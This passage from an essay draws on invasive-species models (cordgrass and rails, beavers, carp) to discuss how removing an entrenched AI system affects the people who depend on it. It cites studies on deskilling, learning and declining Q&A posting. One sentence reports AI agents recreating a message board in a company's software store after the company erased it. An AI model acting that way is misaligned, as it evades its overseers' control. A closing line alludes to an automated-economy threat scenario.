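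The California Ridgway's rail, a marsh bird found almost nowhere outside the bay, did well in the hybrid grass. It nests in tall grass and needs cover when high tides flood the marsh, and people had already destroyed most of the bay's original marshes. Crews began spraying the hybrid on a large scale in the mid-2000s and removed more than 90% of it within a few years. Between 2005 and 2011, the number of rails fell by nearly half. The native grass had not had time to grow back, so many marshes offered the birds little cover for several years.

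Adam Lampert, Alan Hastings and colleagues modelled this conflict in *Optimal approaches for balancing invasive species eradication and endangered species management* (2014). They asked how managers should divide their spending over time between killing the hybrid and planting the native grass, while leaving the rail enough habitat. The best schedule was less intensive treatment over a longer period, at a pace natural regrowth could match. If managers had cared only about eradication, or only about restoration, it would have been best to go as fast as possible.

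Suppose, for example, that the hybrid covers 100 hectares, the rails need cover on 60, and a cleared hectare takes five years to grow enough native grass. No more than 40 hectares can be without cover at once, so crews working at a steady pace can clear eight hectares a year and need twelve and a half years to finish. If planting cuts the wait to two and a half years, they can clear 16 hectares a year and finish in half the time. Restoration therefore speeds up removal if crews can keep the hybrid from spreading in the meantime. This is difficult because its pollen also fertilises native plants and produces more hybrids.

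Managers took roughly this approach. In 2011 the US Fish and Wildlife Service stopped treatment at some of the marshes where rails still depended on the hybrid. Crews planted native grass and shrubs elsewhere, and the service later let treatment resume at some of the marshes where it had stopped. The hybrid now covers a small fraction of its former area, but eradication is taking much longer than managers first planned.

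The case for rapid response still holds, because removing an invader quickly does little harm until other species depend on it. No rails lived in the seaweed that crews poisoned in the California lagoon.

### How long the changes last

The time a habitat needs after removal varies enormously.

| Engineer | What remains after it has gone | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Carp | Cloudy water | 40–60% less cloudy after a year |
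| Ice plant | Salt in the soil | At least two years, weakening over time |
| Beaver | Meadow in place of beech forest | More than 20 years, and probably over a century |
| Shellfish and reef builders | Shells and reefs | From about a year to geological time |

The figures for carp, ice plant and shells come from Gonzalez and colleagues. The ice plant, a Mediterranean species, stores salt in its tissues. When the plant dies, the salt enters the ground and keeps native plants from growing back.

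Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that changes made by allogenic engineers, which alter material outside their own bodies, usually fade within a fraction of the engineer's generation time, while the shells and skeletons of autogenic engineers last much longer. The carp fit this pattern but the beavers do not. A dam may collapse within years of losing its builders, but the forest it drowned takes many beaver generations to return. How long the damage lasts seems to depend more on how slowly the residents regrow than on what the engineer built.

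### When repair feeds the engineer

Gonzalez and colleagues did not compare remedies, but their equations allow it. The analysis here is this reference's own reasoning.

In the fixed-rate model, the residents settle at H1 = δ/b and the engineer at H2 = (T − δ/b)/(1 + δ/ρ). If the total habitat T is 10, the engineering rate b is 2, and δ and ρ are both 8, then H1 is 4 and H2 is 3.

| Remedy | Residents' habitat | Engineer's habitat | Degraded ground |
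|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Triple the recovery rate (ρ = 24) | 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Double the reversion rate (δ = 16) | 8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Raise the reversion rate to 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Tripling the speed at which degraded ground recovers does not help the residents in the long run, because the engineer converts the repaired ground and ends up with 50% more habitat. Destroying engineered habitat faster helps the residents, and once the destruction rate δ reaches 20, the engineer cannot replace the habitat it loses.

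Trapping works in much the same way. If trappers remove a fraction h of the engineers per unit of time, the residents settle at

H1 = δ / (b × (1 − h/r2)),

where r2 is the engineer's maximum growth rate. Trapping at half that rate doubles the residents' habitat to 8, and trapping at 60% of it eventually wipes the engineer out. A weaker effort has to continue forever, because the residents fall back to 4 when it stops.

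The result is different for an engineer that gains nothing from its changes. In the no-benefit model, a fixed group of four engineers (bE = 8) leaves the residents 5 units when ρ is 8. Tripling ρ to 24 now raises this to 7.5, because the engineers do not multiply when there is more habitat to damage. (This assumes that damaged habitat becomes degraded ground at once. If it first passes through an altered stage that decays at δ = 8, the same repair raises the residents' habitat from 3.3 to 4.3, which is still a gain.)

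The right remedy depends on whether the engineer benefits from what it changes. If it does, people should destroy its habitat or remove the engineer before spending much on repair. For example, planting beeches along a stream where beavers still live mostly gives the beavers food and building material. If the engineer doesn't benefit, repair helps even before the engineer is removed.

AI offers examples of both. OpenAI's agents benefited from the message board they made in the company's software store, and they soon had a new one after OpenAI erased it. People who send volunteer projects worthless machine-written bug reports gain nothing from exhausting the reviewers, so adding reviewers would help even while the reports kept coming. Crawlers fall in between because they don't benefit from login walls but do collect whatever people add to the open web, so money spent on better pages can attract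 more of them.

### What would remain after an AI system was switched off

The load on servers and the disturbances to power grids would end almost at once. Changes in people and institutions would remain, and the evidence about them is uneven.

Volunteers are one example. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) reports a drop in posting on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting fell by about 25% relative to similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. As with Wikipedia's lost readers, the decline began as ordinary competition. But the public answers that nobody wrote would still be missing if ChatGPT disappeared, and nobody knows how many contributors would come back.

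Archives have a similar problem. Reddit could let the Wayback Machine save its pages again tomorrow, but the archive could not save posts that users had deleted while it was blocked.

The most direct evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI in other colonoscopies. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. It also did not test how soon the doctors would regain their skill if AI were withdrawn, which is the recovery rate that matters here.

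*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it than students who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. The effect that remains after a system is removed therefore depends partly on its design, which developers can change while the system is still running.

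Dependence can also stop people from removing a system. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a companion or a way of working, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026, when, by its own count, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-4o was only one product, and the same company offered newer substitutes. A hospital or tax office that had dismissed the staff who used to do the work would have much stronger reasons to object.

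Like the rails, these users and institutions have come to live in the engineered habitat, and a sudden removal would harm them even if it helped everyone else. The cordgrass schedule suggests restoring alternatives first, then withdrawing the system only as fast as people can take them up. For example, a bank that plans to stop using AI agents for customer service would reopen its telephone lines and train staff before switching the agents off.

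Keeping some of the old habitat alive throughout takes even less effort. In 2013, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of autopilots could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Unaided practice loses some efficiency every year, but it means that people can do without the automatic system when they have to.

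A gradual withdrawal makes sense only if the system does less harm while it runs than its sudden loss would do. If an AI system were breaking into hospitals' computers, its operator should stop it at once and deal with the disruption afterwards. Cases like Critch's automated economy are difficult because the system does great harm and people also rely on it for food and power. The cordgrass model can help there only if the harm builds slowly enough for people to restore other sources of food and power first.
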